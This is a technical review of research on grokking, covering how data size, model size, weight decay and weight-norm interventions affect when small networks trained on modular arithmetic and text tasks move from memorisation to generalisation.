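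Varma and colleagues' results suggest that networks can generalise from less than 25% of the data, which Singh and colleagues describe as the critical threshold below which generalisation is impossible. Some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalised from about 2,000 sums or fewer when trained for millions of epochs, and networks that had already learned the rule could keep it with even fewer sums. The moduli in the two studies are close enough for a reasonable comparison. Even 20% of the sums modulo 107 is probably above the point where the generalising circuit becomes more efficient than the memorising one, so the teacher seems to have helped the student find a circuit that weight decay would favour anyway.

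Distillation also changes what the student must fit, from a single correct answer to the teacher's probability for every possible answer. Memorising these probabilities should take more weight norm than memorising single answers, which would lower D_crit. The experiment therefore does not show that a less efficient circuit can win when the training task stays the same. Singh and colleagues' separate objection, based on rising weight norms, concerns whether weight decay is needed at all.

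They also trained a larger transformer on both moduli at once, using 35% of the sums modulo 113 and 25% to 35% of the sums modulo 107. Ordinary training failed when either set was too small. When the network learned only from two generalising teachers, it generalised even with 25% of the sums modulo 107, though not perfectly, because the teacher for that modulus was also imperfect.

In a third experiment, a network that had generalised on one modulus continued training on the other. It learned the new task quickly, as expected if it could reuse much of the old circuit, but soon forgot the old task. Adding distillation preserved performance on the old task, and the network did well on the new one even with 10% of the new task's data. With a new training set smaller than the supposed threshold, accuracy stayed around 92% until about step 28,000 and then jumped to 100%. This again shows that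 the outcome depends strongly on the circuits a network starts with.

### Critical data size in language tasks

Zhu and colleagues also looked for a threshold in text classification. They trained one-layer transformers to classify film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp as positive or negative. To delay generalisation, they used a method based on *Omnigrok*, making the starting weights ten times larger than usual and applying weak weight decay.

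On IMDB, the network fitted its training reviews while test accuracy stayed at chance (50%). After about 350,000 steps, test accuracy jumped to about 87%. Much of this delay probably comes from the enlarged weights. With λ at 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone needs about 230,000 steps to undo a tenfold enlargement.

The amount of data had a more gradual effect than in modular addition. Even with too few IMDB reviews, the networks reached about 67% accuracy, and this rose to about 80% as the training set grew. On Yelp, cutting the 352,232 training reviews to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5%, and Zhu and colleagues needed this smaller set to see a clear delay. They found a similar but noisier pattern on a question-answering task about medical research.

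On IMDB, Zhu and colleagues also varied the network's width from 16 to 256 and its number of layers from two to six. Larger networks needed more reviews to reach the same accuracy, and average accuracy across all training-set sizes fell as width increased. The researchers suggest that this may be specific to their artificial settings, since larger language models normally make better use of the same data.

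These experiments show that delayed generalisation on text can depend on the amount of data. They do not test the efficiency theory, because Zhu and colleagues did not separate a memorising circuit from a generalising one or measure how much norm either would need. Reviews also contain many partial clues, such as single approving words, that work on unseen examples but are not a complete rule. A network can learn these one at a time, which would make it improve gradually even if no two circuits compete for the whole task.

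## Model size, learning speed and which circuit comes first

Efficiency predicts which circuit should be stronger once training settles, but not which one a network learns first. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, generalisation came late because the two circuits developed at different speeds. So whether a real network memorises first should depend on how fast it learns each circuit, and both speeds change with the network's size.

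### Why a circuit with several parts starts slowly

The trigonometric circuit works only if the embedding, the attention heads, the neurons and the final matrices all handle the same frequencies. Varma and colleagues modelled their slow circuit as a product of two factors, and the same idea extends to circuits with more parts. If such a circuit's contribution to the correct logit is the product of its parts' strengths, the gradient for each part is proportional to the product of the other parts' strengths.

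If n parts all have the same strength x and the push from the loss is constant, each part grows at a rate of xⁿ⁻¹, so the time needed to grow from 0.01 to 1 rises steeply with n.

| Number of parts | Growth rate | Time to grow from 0.01 to 1 (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | x | 4.6 |
| 3 | x² | 99 |
| 4 | x³ | 5,000 |

A memorising circuit uses the same layers as a generalising one, so the number of parts alone cannot explain why networks learn it sooner. The reason is probably that more arrangements of weights can produce it. It can use almost any features that tell the training examples apart, and random starting weights already supply plenty of those. A generalising circuit needs a few specific features, which are only faintly present in random weights.

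Experiments that supply one of the parts support this explanation. Jeong and colleagues removed nearly all the delay on permutations by confining the embedding to the directions needed for the rule. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) cites a similar result by Pearce and colleagues (2023), whose network generalised immediately when it had a fixed circular embedding.

The times in the table apply to plain gradient descent. Adam rescales updates, so a weak gradient does not by itself mean slow learning. But a weight shared by both circuits receives the sum of their gradients, and the memorising circuit's gradient may be much larger early in training. The simple model therefore makes a slow start for the generalising circuit plausible, but it does not predict how long that start lasts in a transformer.

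### Room to memorise

Song and Ye asked how large a transformer must be before it memorises first and generalises later. A natural guess is that it only needs to be large enough to store its training answers.

Song and Ye estimated how much a transformer can memorise by training small transformers on random labels and counting the bits each network stored. With V possible outputs, specifying a label takes log₂V bits under a uniform guess and −log₂q bits if the network gives the correct label probability q. The network has stored the difference, log₂V + log₂q bits, about that example. For each of six widths, they took the largest total over a range of training-set sizes. This maximum rose by about 0.785 bits for every additional weight.

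Division modulo 113 has 113 × 112 = 12,656 valid pairs, because the divisor can't be zero. Half, or 6,328, form the training set. The network's output is one of 115 tokens (the 113 numbers, the division sign and the equals sign), so specifying each label takes log₂115, or about 6.85, bits.

6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits

43,300 / 0.785 ≈ 55,000 weights

In Song and Ye's design, a network of this size has a width of about 38. At a modulus of 107, the same calculation gives a required size of about 49,000 weights, yet at least one of ten runs with 137,000 weights generalised without delay.

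### How long each circuit takes to learn

A model with enough capacity to memorise its training data can still be slow to do so, so Song and Ye measured two learning times in two-layer transformers with a single attention head. They used ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, dozens of widths and ten seeds per setting, all with λ = 1.

- Memorisation time is the number of epochs a network needs to fit 99% of a training set with random labels. This set has as many examples as the division task.
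- Generalisation time is the number of epochs a network trained on division needs to answer 99% of the unseen problems.

Memorisation time depended mainly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the labels take up. Results for different moduli and widths fell roughly on one curve:

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.11 f)

The following values apply this formula to a modulus of 113.

| Share of capacity used (f) | Number of weights | Epochs to memorise |
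|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1,840,000 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 552,000 | 37 |
| 0.25 | 221,000 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 110,000 | 3,100 |

A network with 110,000 weights could store all the answers using half its capacity, but memorising them would take thousands of epochs. If it learns the rule sooner, it never goes through a phase of pure memorisation.

The formula is least reliable for small networks. Song and Ye fitted it only to runs that finished within 5,000 epochs, which excluded the slowest 1,076 of the 4,400 runs. In two extra runs with a longer limit and f at about 0.49, memorising took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, whereas the formula gives about 2,700. This error strengthens the case for immediate generalisation in small networks, because they take even longer to memorise than the formula suggests.

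Generalisation time also fell as networks grew, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of weights. Together, the two times produce three regimes:

- **Underfitting.** The smallest networks reach high accuracy on neither the training problems nor the unseen ones.
- **Immediate generalisation.** Somewhat larger networks learn the rule before they could have memorised the answers.
- **Delayed generalisation.** Still larger networks memorise faster than they learn the rule, so test accuracy rises only after training accuracy.

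At moduli of 113 and 139, the smallest networks that answered nearly everything correctly had slightly fewer weights than they should need to store the training answers, so implementing the rule evidently takes fewer weights than memorising the answers.

### Where the two times cross

Memorisation time falls more steeply with size than generalisation time, so the two curves cross. To locate the crossing with formulas, Song and Ye fitted both times again over a different range of f. With P for the number of weights and p for the modulus, they obtained

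generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.452) · P^(−1.11)

memorisation time ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5 f)

For p = 113, these curves cross at about 240,000 weights, more than four times what storing the answers requires.

Song and Ye compared the network size at which their measured times crossed with the size of the smallest network in which all ten runs generalised late. Across the ten moduli, the two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988. The crossing predicted the start of delayed generalisation better than the modulus or the storage estimate alone, but its predictions were consistently too high. The delay typically began in networks with 32% fewer weights than predicted.

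One possible reason for this offset is that random labels are harder to fit than real answers. A network that has partly learned the rule can answer some training problems correctly, which shortens the time it needs to fit the rest. The inputs in the random-label runs were also random, so the network was not trained on properly formed division problems. Song and Ye also measured generalisation time in networks that were memorising at the same time, and their framework does not account for any interference between the two processes.

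The strong correlation is weaker evidence than an independent forecast would be, because the generalisation time and the delay come from the same test-accuracy curves. The position of the crossing also depends on how one measures training accuracy. Song and Ye recorded it during each epoch with dropout on. When they measured it after each epoch with dropout off, random-label memorisation appeared two to fourteen times faster.

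The delays near the crossing are also very short. At a modulus of 107 and a width of 64, the shortest of the ten delays was a single epoch, or about a dozen steps. The crossing marks where the order of the two events changes, but it is of little use for predicting when a network will take thousands of extra steps to generalise.

For addition and multiplication, the delay began in networks with about 60% fewer weights than those at the crossing, and the crossing did not predict the start of the delay detectably better than the storage estimate did. Each comparison included only six cases. When Song and Ye varied weight decay, they could locate both the crossing and the start of the delay in only 19 of 42 cases, and the offset between the two changed with the weight decay. Their framework therefore needs recalibrating for each task and training procedure.

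### A predicted limit at larger moduli

According to the second fitted formula, memorising takes at least 2.94 epochs however large the network, while the predicted generalisation time keeps falling towards zero as networks grow. Very large networks should therefore generalise before they memorise, as small ones do. Delayed generalisation should occur only between the two network sizes at which the predicted times are equal, one moderate and one much larger.

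This interval shrinks as the modulus grows. If x stands for 15.5 f, the two times are equal when

x − b ln x = R(p)

where b is 1.11 and R(p) collects everything that depends on the modulus. The left side has its minimum at x = b. R(p) falls as p grows, and once it drops below that minimum, the curves no longer meet. Song and Ye calculated that this happens at p ≈ 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Beyond it, no size of network should generalise late in every run.

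They then trained networks at larger moduli, using 18 widths at 197, from about 110,000 to 10 million weights, and 19 widths over a similar range at 199. No setting at 193, 197 or 199 had all ten runs generalise late, but five settings beyond the predicted limit did, three at 173 and one each at 181 and 191.

The trend agrees with the prediction, but the delay did not disappear. At a modulus of 197 and a width of 316, eight of ten runs still generalised one or two epochs late. Crossings also appeared in a separate set of measurements with five seeds, at moduli from 173 to 197, where the formulas predict none. The formulas place the limit at f ≈ 0.07, well below the range of about 0.22 to 2.75 from which Song and Ye selected data for the fit.

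A larger modulus also means more training data, because Song and Ye trained on half of the pairs at each modulus. When they reduced this share at a modulus of 197, consistent delays returned.

| Share of pairs used for training | Smallest network with a delay in all five runs |
|---|---|
| 40% | About 760,000 weights |
| 30% | About 210,000 weights |
| 25% | About 110,000 weights |

The predicted limit is thus a version of what Power and colleagues observed on permutations, where the delay disappeared when the network had plenty of data.

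### Networks too small to memorise everything

Huang and colleagues also varied model and data size, but explained the results mainly through efficiency. They estimated how much one-layer transformers of different widths can memorise by training them on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 with random labels. They gave a + b and b + a the same label, so that a network could store them together, as it can with real sums. Wider networks memorised more. They also needed fewer examples to generalise on real sums, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a lower critical dataset size. They derived four outcomes from these two trends.

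| Size of the training set | Outcome |
|---|---|
| More than the network can memorise | Memorises some examples, then generalises while training accuracy is still rising |
| Small enough to memorise, below the critical size | Only memorises |
| Close to the critical size | Generalises late and partially |
| Small enough to memorise, above the critical size | Memorises everything, then generalises late |

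Huang and colleagues call the outcome in the top row "progression". They observed it in only some runs of width-8 networks trained on 3,000 examples. The weight norm rose as these networks began to generalise, but fell in wider networks that had first memorised all their training examples. The rule helps a small network answer training examples that it has no room to store, so cross-entropy alone favours learning it. The generalising circuit can therefore win even if it doesn't need a smaller norm to produce the same logits, because the memorising circuit cannot produce those logits at all.

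A larger network can generalise worse than a smaller one. With 2,600 training examples, the smallest networks generalised partially, those with widths between 24 and 40 scored zero on unseen sums, and accuracy rose again at greater widths. This rise, fall and second rise with model size is a form of double descent. The mid-sized networks had enough capacity to memorise but too little data to favour learning the rule. With 4,000 or 5,000 examples, accuracy improved steadily with width.

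Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would make the dip deeper, because it would raise the critical dataset size without changing how much a network can memorise. They tested this on (a + b)² mod 113 with 3,000 examples. Accuracy fell to zero at a width of 24, whereas ordinary addition with the same number of examples showed only a shallow dip at widths of 28 to 36.

Huang and colleagues measured test accuracy at the end of training, not the norm that each circuit needs, so these results do not establish that wider networks make the generalising circuit more efficient. Song and Ye found that larger transformers learn the rule faster, which offers another explanation, since a wider network could then generalise from fewer examples within the same training time.

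Huang and colleagues also trained networks on 3,000 ordinary additions together with 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions with random answers. The subtractions had no rule to learn, so the network had to keep memorising them. Networks began to generalise on addition only when they were about 1,570 times larger than those that could learn addition alone. The number of subtractions made little difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that only a very large network has enough spare weights to learn the rule, and giving each task its own weights did reduce the required size. They reported the best of three runs at each size, so the results don't show how these networks usually perform.

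### Data and weight decay compared with width

Training time can be more sensitive to the amount of data than to the size of the network. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, by Kataria, covers 384 configurations of MLPs with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Its full power law for the runs that generalised is

time to generalise ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

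where H is the width, D the share of all examples used for training and η the learning rate. Doubling the data therefore makes generalisation about four times as fast, and doubling λ makes it 1.6 times as fast, but doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times as fast.

Song and Ye found a much stronger effect of size than Kataria did. In their formula, doubling a transformer's width cuts the time to generalise by more than a factor of four, because the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width. The range of widths tested may explain part of this difference. Kataria tested three widths, from 128 to 512, while Song and Ye's networks started at a width of 20 and included many that could barely store their training data. The two sets of results are closer for weight decay. At a modulus of 113, Song and Ye found that the time to generalise varied as λ^(−0.51).

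The exponent for data is an average over training shares from 30% to 97%, and it understates the effect near the threshold. Power and colleagues measured a steep rise in waiting time on permutations when the training share fell from 30% to 25% of the data, and matching it would take an exponent between about −9 and −11. Kataria's formula explains 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the waiting time.

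Kataria also proposes a critical weight decay of about 1, below which networks remain stuck in memorisation. Nearly all networks at or above this value generalised, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. But some networks did generalise at 0.1, and every run stopped after 150,000 steps, so the rest might have generalised with longer training.

### Architecture and regularisation

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, tested whether transformers generalise later than MLPs because of their design or how researchers train them. The training set was 20% of all sums modulo 97. In the initial comparison, the average delay between memorisation and generalisation was 50,800 steps for a one-layer transformer and 45,600 for a four-layer MLP, a ratio of 1.11.

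They then varied weight decay for each design, with three runs per value.

| λ for the MLP | Average delay in steps | λ for the transformer | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | None generalised | 0.01 | None generalised |
| 0.0001 | 220,000 | 0.1 | 203,000 |
| 0.0005 | 45,000 | 0.5 | 35,000 |
| 0.001 | 25,000 | 1 | 44,000 |
| 0.002 | Did not fit the training data | 2 | 65,000 |
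| 0.005 | Did not fit the training data | 5 | 24,000 |

Doubling the MLP's weight decay coefficient, λ, from its best value prevented even memorisation. The λ values for the two models are not directly comparable, because the transformer used AdamW and the MLP used ordinary gradient descent with momentum. The transformer's best λ was 5,000 times larger than the MLP's, but after accounting for learning rates and momentum, weight decay shrank the transformer's weights only about 17 times faster per step than the MLP's.

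Manir and Rupa ran each design five times at its best λ and measured average delays of 50,800 steps for the transformer and 26,800 for the MLP. They conclude that architecture has a moderate effect, a factor of 1.9. But the transformer's average was the same as at λ = 1, so the ratio grew only because the MLP's delay fell. The transformer's delays also varied widely between runs, and the two designs still used different optimisers. On multiplication, the ratio was 1.4.

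Their results on depth have a similar problem. Four-layer MLPs with a width of 256 failed to generalise in all five runs, while two-layer ones generalised in four out of five. The four-layer networks never fitted their training data, so their failure is not evidence about escaping from memorisation. With a width of 512, weaker weight decay and a higher learning rate, four-layer MLPs generalised every time.

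A comparison of neuron types is cleaner because the rest of the set-up, including width, optimiser and weight decay, stayed the same. Those wider four-layer networks generalised after an average delay of 196,800 steps with ReLU, the usual cut-off at zero, and 45,600 steps with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.

Where layer normalisation is placed can also change how quickly a network generalises, while barely changing the network's size. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, added it at different points in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The network generalised fastest when they normalised the input to the MLP. When they normalised only the inputs that determine the attention shares, it did not generalise within 10,000 epochs. They suggest that a network without normalisation can use the magnitude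 of the MLP's input as a shortcut for memorising. As evidence, they report that removing the differences in magnitude raised the training loss sharply while the network was memorising, but much less once it had generalised.

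## Experiments that hold or change the weight norm

If weight decay makes a network generalise by lowering its weight norm, changing the norm directly should change when the network generalises. Researchers first tested this by rescaling the starting weights and later by holding the norm constant throughout training.

### A moderate weight norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argued that networks generalise when their weight norm lies in a moderate range. A network that starts above this range can fit its training data but generalises only once weight decay has lowered its norm. They produced delayed generalisation on tasks involving images, language and molecules by rescaling the starting weights.

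If only weight decay acts on the norm, the norm shrinks by the same fraction at every step. It therefore falls exponentially, and the time it takes to reach the moderate range is inversely proportional to λ.

These experiments show that starting with a large weight norm can delay generalisation, but they do not show that the norm itself causes the delay. Larger starting weights also make the network's first outputs larger, and an update of a given size changes the weights by a smaller proportion.

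### Predicting the delay from the norm

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* expresses this account as a formula. Once a network fits its training data, the gradient is weak, and weight decay multiplies each weight by about 1 − ηλ at every step. This multiplies the squared norm, V = ||W||², by about 1 − 2ηλ, so the time V takes to fall from one value to another depends on the logarithm of their ratio.

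Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, adapted the formula to AdamW:

delay ≈ log(V_mem / V_*) / (2κηλ)

Here V_mem is the squared norm when training accuracy reaches 99%, and V_* is the squared norm at which the network generalises. The factor κ is there because AdamW's gradient updates partly rebuild the weights that decay removes. It is unrelated to the κ in the efficiency model, which describes how logits grow with the weights.

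Suppose η = 0.001, λ = 1, and the squared norm must fall to a quarter of its value. With κ = 1, the delay is log 4 / 0.002, or about 690 steps. The researchers measured a κ of about 0.24 in one-layer transformers, which lengthens the delay to about 2,900 steps. In their other designs, κ ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37, and they have no theory that predicts its value.

Truong Xuan Khanh, of the Hanoi company Clevix, is an author of both papers and of the three described below, which cover the clamp, recombination and spectral-entropy experiments. All five are preprints about tiny networks, and because they come from one group, none is an independent check on the others.

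Truong and colleagues set κ and V_* from one combination of learning rate, weight decay and modulus, then predicted the delay in 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The average error was 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. This is about as accurate as a prediction can be, since the delay varies by about 20% between runs that differ only in random seed. Over 46 runs that included other moduli and an MLP, the average error was 23.3%, but it was 67% at a modulus of 53.

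This accuracy is weaker evidence about the norm than it seems, because the ratio of V_* to V_mem varied by only about 14% between settings. Its logarithm was therefore nearly constant, which made the predicted delay approximately inversely proportional to ηλ. When the researchers compared runs directly, the logarithm of the ratio between the norm at memorisation and the final norm explained only 8% of the variance in the delay.

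The earlier paper varied the norm ratio more, by changing the modulus and the task. As the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the ratio and the delay both fell, as predicted, and the correlation between predicted and measured delays was 0.91. But the measured delay fell more than predicted, from 2,086 steps to 585 rather than from 1,679 to 1,004. Modular multiplication at a modulus of 97 fits the prediction less well. Its delay was 3.5 times as long as that of addition, which the paper attributes to a larger memorising norm, but the measured norms make the logarithm only about a fifth larger.

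The learning rate's effect is also less regular than the formula implies. Reducing η from 0.001 to 0.0001 should have made generalisation about ten times slower, but the average time rose from 1,760 steps to about 100,000. In Kataria's MLPs, by contrast, the time to generalise depended less strongly on η and λ than the formula implies.

### Weight-decay regimes

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* also explains why its networks generalised reliably only when λ was between 0.1 and 1, using the squared norms from runs in the same sweep that fell outside that range.

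| λ | Squared norm at memorisation | Squared norm at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 1 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2 | 599 | 602 |

According to the paper, the two weakest settings failed because there was no norm gap to drive generalisation. But these runs lasted 15,000 steps, and the norm may not have had time to fall, so the table does not show that such a gap is impossible.

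With λ = 2, weight decay kept the norm low from the start, so the network never passed through a high-norm memorising state. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that generalisation can lag behind memorisation only if the norm is higher at memorisation than after generalisation. The three runs that still generalised at this setting would contradict that result if they had memorised early, but the paper does not report when they memorised.

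### Why shrinking the weights is not enough

Multiplying all the weights of a simple network by the same positive number changes the size of its logits but not their order, so a falling norm cannot correct a wrong answer by itself. The weights also have to change relative to one another, which changes the direction of the weight vector.

Truong and colleagues measured the change in the weights' direction as the angle between the current weights and the weights at memorisation. In six runs that generalised, test accuracy rose when the angle was around 47°. Over a wider range of settings, the angle averaged 53°, with a standard deviation of 8°. In these networks, the norm approached its final value about four times as fast as the direction did.

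They then froze the norm in three runs and switched off weight decay in three others, in each case at the moment of memorisation. All three control runs generalised, but none of these six did, and their angles stayed between about 10° and 13°.

This suggests that something about a high norm, or the absence of weight decay, keeps the weights from changing direction. It cannot show that a network with a high norm never generalises, because every run had a limited number of steps and the frozen norm, about 109, was more than twice the norm of about 48 at which the control runs generalised.

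### Holding the norm at different values

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the norm at several values and waited, to distinguish networks that never generalise from those that generalise very late. Their main network was an MLP with an embedding and one hidden layer of 256 neurons. It learned addition modulo 59 from 40% of the sums, with λ = 1.

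In the first experiments, the norm could change freely. It rose while the network memorised, peaked at around step 340, and then fell. The norm at which the network generalised stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 when the share of sums used for training ranged from 30% to 65%. With λ = 3, it stayed at about 49 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to generalise changed sevenfold. These results make it look as if a network must reach a particular norm before it can generalise.

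In the clamp experiment, the researchers intervened at a step after memorisation but before generalisation. From then on, they rescaled all the weights after every update to keep the norm at a fixed multiple ρ of 54.6, its natural value at generalisation. They used 16 seeds for each setting, and runs with the same seed were identical until the intervention.

| ρ | Norm | Median steps to generalise, η = 0.001 | Median steps to generalise, η = 0.008 |
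|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at all of these norms. A few runs at ρ = 1.30 had not generalised when training stopped at 30,000 steps, so the figure of 27,925 is slightly too low. When the researchers repeated that setting with a limit of 160,000 steps, every run generalised.

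There is therefore no threshold norm in this range that a network has to reach before it generalises. The stable value in free training is the norm the network happens to have when it generalises under ordinary weight decay. The time to generalise still rises very steeply with the norm. Between ρ = 0.85 and 1.25, it was roughly proportional to e^(7.6ρ), so raising the norm by a tenth of its natural value about doubled the wait. Beyond that range, the increase was slower than exponential. No run at ρ = 1.30 and η = 0.001 generalised within 20,000 steps, so anyone who stopped the experiment by then would have concluded that a high norm prevents generalisation. The six frozen or undecayed transformers may also have been stopped too early.

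The pattern was similar at moduli of 41, 53, 59 and 71, with exponents between 7.1 and 7.9. At a modulus of 31, networks held at ρ = 0.85 memorised but did not generalise within the time allowed. Networks with a very small weight norm may be unable to produce the logits that the rule requires, so there could be a minimum norm for generalisation, although the experiment found no maximum.

Rescaling the weights after every update did not itself cause the delay, because at ρ = 1.00 the networks generalised about as soon as in free training. In this network, changing the norm had little effect on generalisation time unless the change was maintained. A single rescaling to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the natural value left the median time within about 15% of the control, because the norm drifted back. Small starting weights did not speed up generalisation either, for the same reason.

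*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* suggests that smaller weights help because each update changes them by a larger proportion. Relative update size may contribute to the results here, but it cannot account for most of the effect. The highest norm in the table is about 1.5 times the lowest, so if only relative update size mattered, the wait should have grown by a similar factor. Instead, it grew 19-fold at η = 0.001. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the wait by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

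It is less clear whether a high norm has any effect that weak weight decay does not. Truong and colleagues compared the clamped networks with freely trained ones at values of λ from 1 to 8. Networks held below the natural norm behaved like free networks with stronger weight decay. Those held above it matched none of the free networks, and the researchers concluded that no weight-decay setting reaches such slow, high-norm states. But their comparison excluded λ below 1, and elsewhere in the paper they report that networks with λ = 0.3 generalise at a norm of about 63, the same norm as at ρ = 1.15.

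### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation removes much of the effect that a network's total weight norm can have on its outputs, because doubling the weights just before a normalisation layer leaves that layer's output almost unchanged.

In the same study, a one-layer transformer with layer normalisation generalised at different total weight norms depending on the amount of training data, with a standard deviation of 15 to 17% of the mean. The norm of its final matrix, which comes after the last normalisation and sets the size of the logits, varied by only 3 to 5%. Holding this norm above its natural value at most doubled the time to generalise, and holding the norm of an earlier group of weights had a similar effect.

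Without layer normalisation, the strong effect returned. The transformer's natural norm at generalisation was about 37.

| ρ | Median steps to generalise |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | 99,920 |

The waiting time grew as about e^(15ρ) up to ρ = 1.15. It also grew exponentially in the MLP, but the coefficient of ρ in the exponent was half as large.

Truong and colleagues summarise a related experiment from *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026). In a transformer with layer normalisation, limiting the weight norm did not change how the attention heads specialised after generalisation, but resetting the heads did. This agrees with the weak effect of the clamp on such networks, but the study does not repeat the clamp experiment, which measured how long generalisation takes.

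The results held only partly for an MLP without layer normalisation trained on sparse parity. The weight norm at which the network generalised again hardly depended on the learning rate, but it did depend on the amount of data. Holding the norm high had the same effect as using weaker weight decay. Truong and colleagues suggest that sparse parity has many generalising solutions at different norms, while the generalising solution for modular addition is nearly unique, but they did not test this.

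### Joining one network's norm to another's direction

A network's weights can be written as a norm multiplied by a direction, which is a vector with the same number of entries and a norm of 1. The clamp changes the norm, while training determines the direction. Truong (2026) set both in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*. Truong took two one-layer transformers that had started from different seeds and had not yet generalised, combined one network's direction with the other's norm, and continued training.

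The tasks were addition and multiplication modulo 59, with ten pairs of networks for each and no seed in more than one pair. Key frequencies differ between seeds, so Truong could tell which parent's circuit a combined network had formed by comparing the frequencies in its embedding with those of each fully trained parent.

In all 40 combinations, the final circuit resembled the circuit of the parent that supplied the direction. A control replaced the second parent's direction with a random one at the same angle from the first parent's. The control networks resembled neither parent more than the other, so the effect came from the particular direction, not just the size of the change.

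The norm influenced timing, but this effect was weaker. When a network received another network's norm, its delay moved about 30% of the way towards the other network's delay. Exchanging the norm of only one group of layers had no measurable effect.

Neither result is very surprising. The direction contains all the relative sizes of the weights, while the norm is a single number, so it would be hard for the norm to determine which frequencies a network uses. The norms were also exchanged only once, and one-off changes had little effect in the clamp experiment because the norm soon drifted back. The same drift would explain why the delay moved only part of the way here.

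Truong also ran a more informative experiment, moving the direction gradually from one parent's to the other's while keeping the first parent's norm. The final circuit usually resembled the first parent up to a certain point and then switched to the second, and it did not become a blend. The switch came between 24% and 44% of the way along for recipients with a high norm, and between 64% and 89% for those with a low norm. The ranges did not overlap for any of the 20 pairs.

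The comparison does not establish whether a high norm makes a developing circuit easier to overwrite, because the low-norm networks were also closer to generalising and so probably had more developed circuits. Truong therefore describes the norm as a predictor of the switching point. Testing whether it is also a cause would require changing a network's norm at a fixed stage of development and seeing whether the switching point moves.

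Both parents in each pair would have generalised, so the experiment is about which of two generalising circuits develops, not whether the network memorises or generalises.

### Delaying generalisation without changing the norm

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a case in which two networks generalised at different times even though their weight norms followed the same path. This suggests that the norm alone does not set the time of generalisation.

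They measured how evenly the activations just before a network's output spread across directions. They calculated this measure, spectral entropy, much like the effective rank of the embedding, but from the activations instead of the weights. Spectral entropy is 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one.

One-layer transformers learned addition modulo 97 from 20% of the sums. Their spectral entropy began at about 0.78 and had fallen to about 0.61 by the time they generalised, at step 14,360 on average. In all ten runs, the entropy started to drop sharply before test accuracy rose, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

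The researchers mixed the activations of different training examples to keep the entropy high. Each example kept 90% of its own activations and received 10% of another's before the network computed its loss.

| Training | Runs that generalised | Average step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| With mixing | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
| With mixing and the normal path of the norm | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

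In the last row, the researchers kept rescaling the weights so that the norm at each stage of training matched its average in normal runs. Generalisation still came 8,304 steps later, so something other than the total norm can strongly affect the timing.

The researchers conclude that falling entropy, not the norm, mainly drives generalisation, but their intervention does not isolate entropy very well. Mixing in a tenth of another example's activations also pushes the logits towards that example's answer. This interferes with learning the training sums, which might itself delay generalisation. In MLPs, the entropy fell without any generalisation. The correlation of −0.82 between spectral entropy and how closely the activations align with sine and cosine waves suggests that falling entropy is mostly a sign that the trigonometric circuit is forming.

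These runs are also hard to reconcile with the delay law, which requires the norm to decrease between memorisation and generalisation. Their norm rose and then levelled off, and the networks that had generalised had high norms. The modulus, learning rate and λ were the same as in the main experiments of *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, but these networks trained on 20% of the sums instead of 50%. The law may therefore hold only when there is plenty of training data, even for a single task.

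### Total norm and efficiency

A network's total norm does not measure how efficient its circuits are, because efficiency also depends on the logits they produce. In the efficiency model with exponent κ = 2, P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, a circuit with a logit of w has a squared norm of P²w. A generalising circuit with a logit of 9 and a memorising circuit with a logit of 2.25 therefore both have a squared norm of 9, although the generalising circuit is far more efficient.

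For the same reason, the total norm alone is not enough to tell whether a network has become more efficient. The norm may fall because a more efficient circuit has taken over, or because the network has become less confident in its answers. Differences in confidence may explain why networks trained with λ = 0.3 generalised at a higher norm than those with λ = 3, since weaker decay allows larger logits. A network can also become more efficient while its norm rises, provided its logits rise faster. Minegishi and colleagues' sparse subnetworks generalised sooner than full networks with the same starting norm, which is also consistent with the efficiency theory.

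The clamp experiment comes closer to a test because it holds the weight norm fixed while the logits can change. It also makes weight decay almost irrelevant, since decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor and the clamp immediately restores them. That leaves only cross-entropy to drive training, and at a fixed norm it is lower for weights that put the correct answers' logits further above the others. If the generalising circuit produces larger logits for the same norm, training should shift norm towards it whatever the total norm. The networks did generalise at nearly every norm tested, as this argument predicts.

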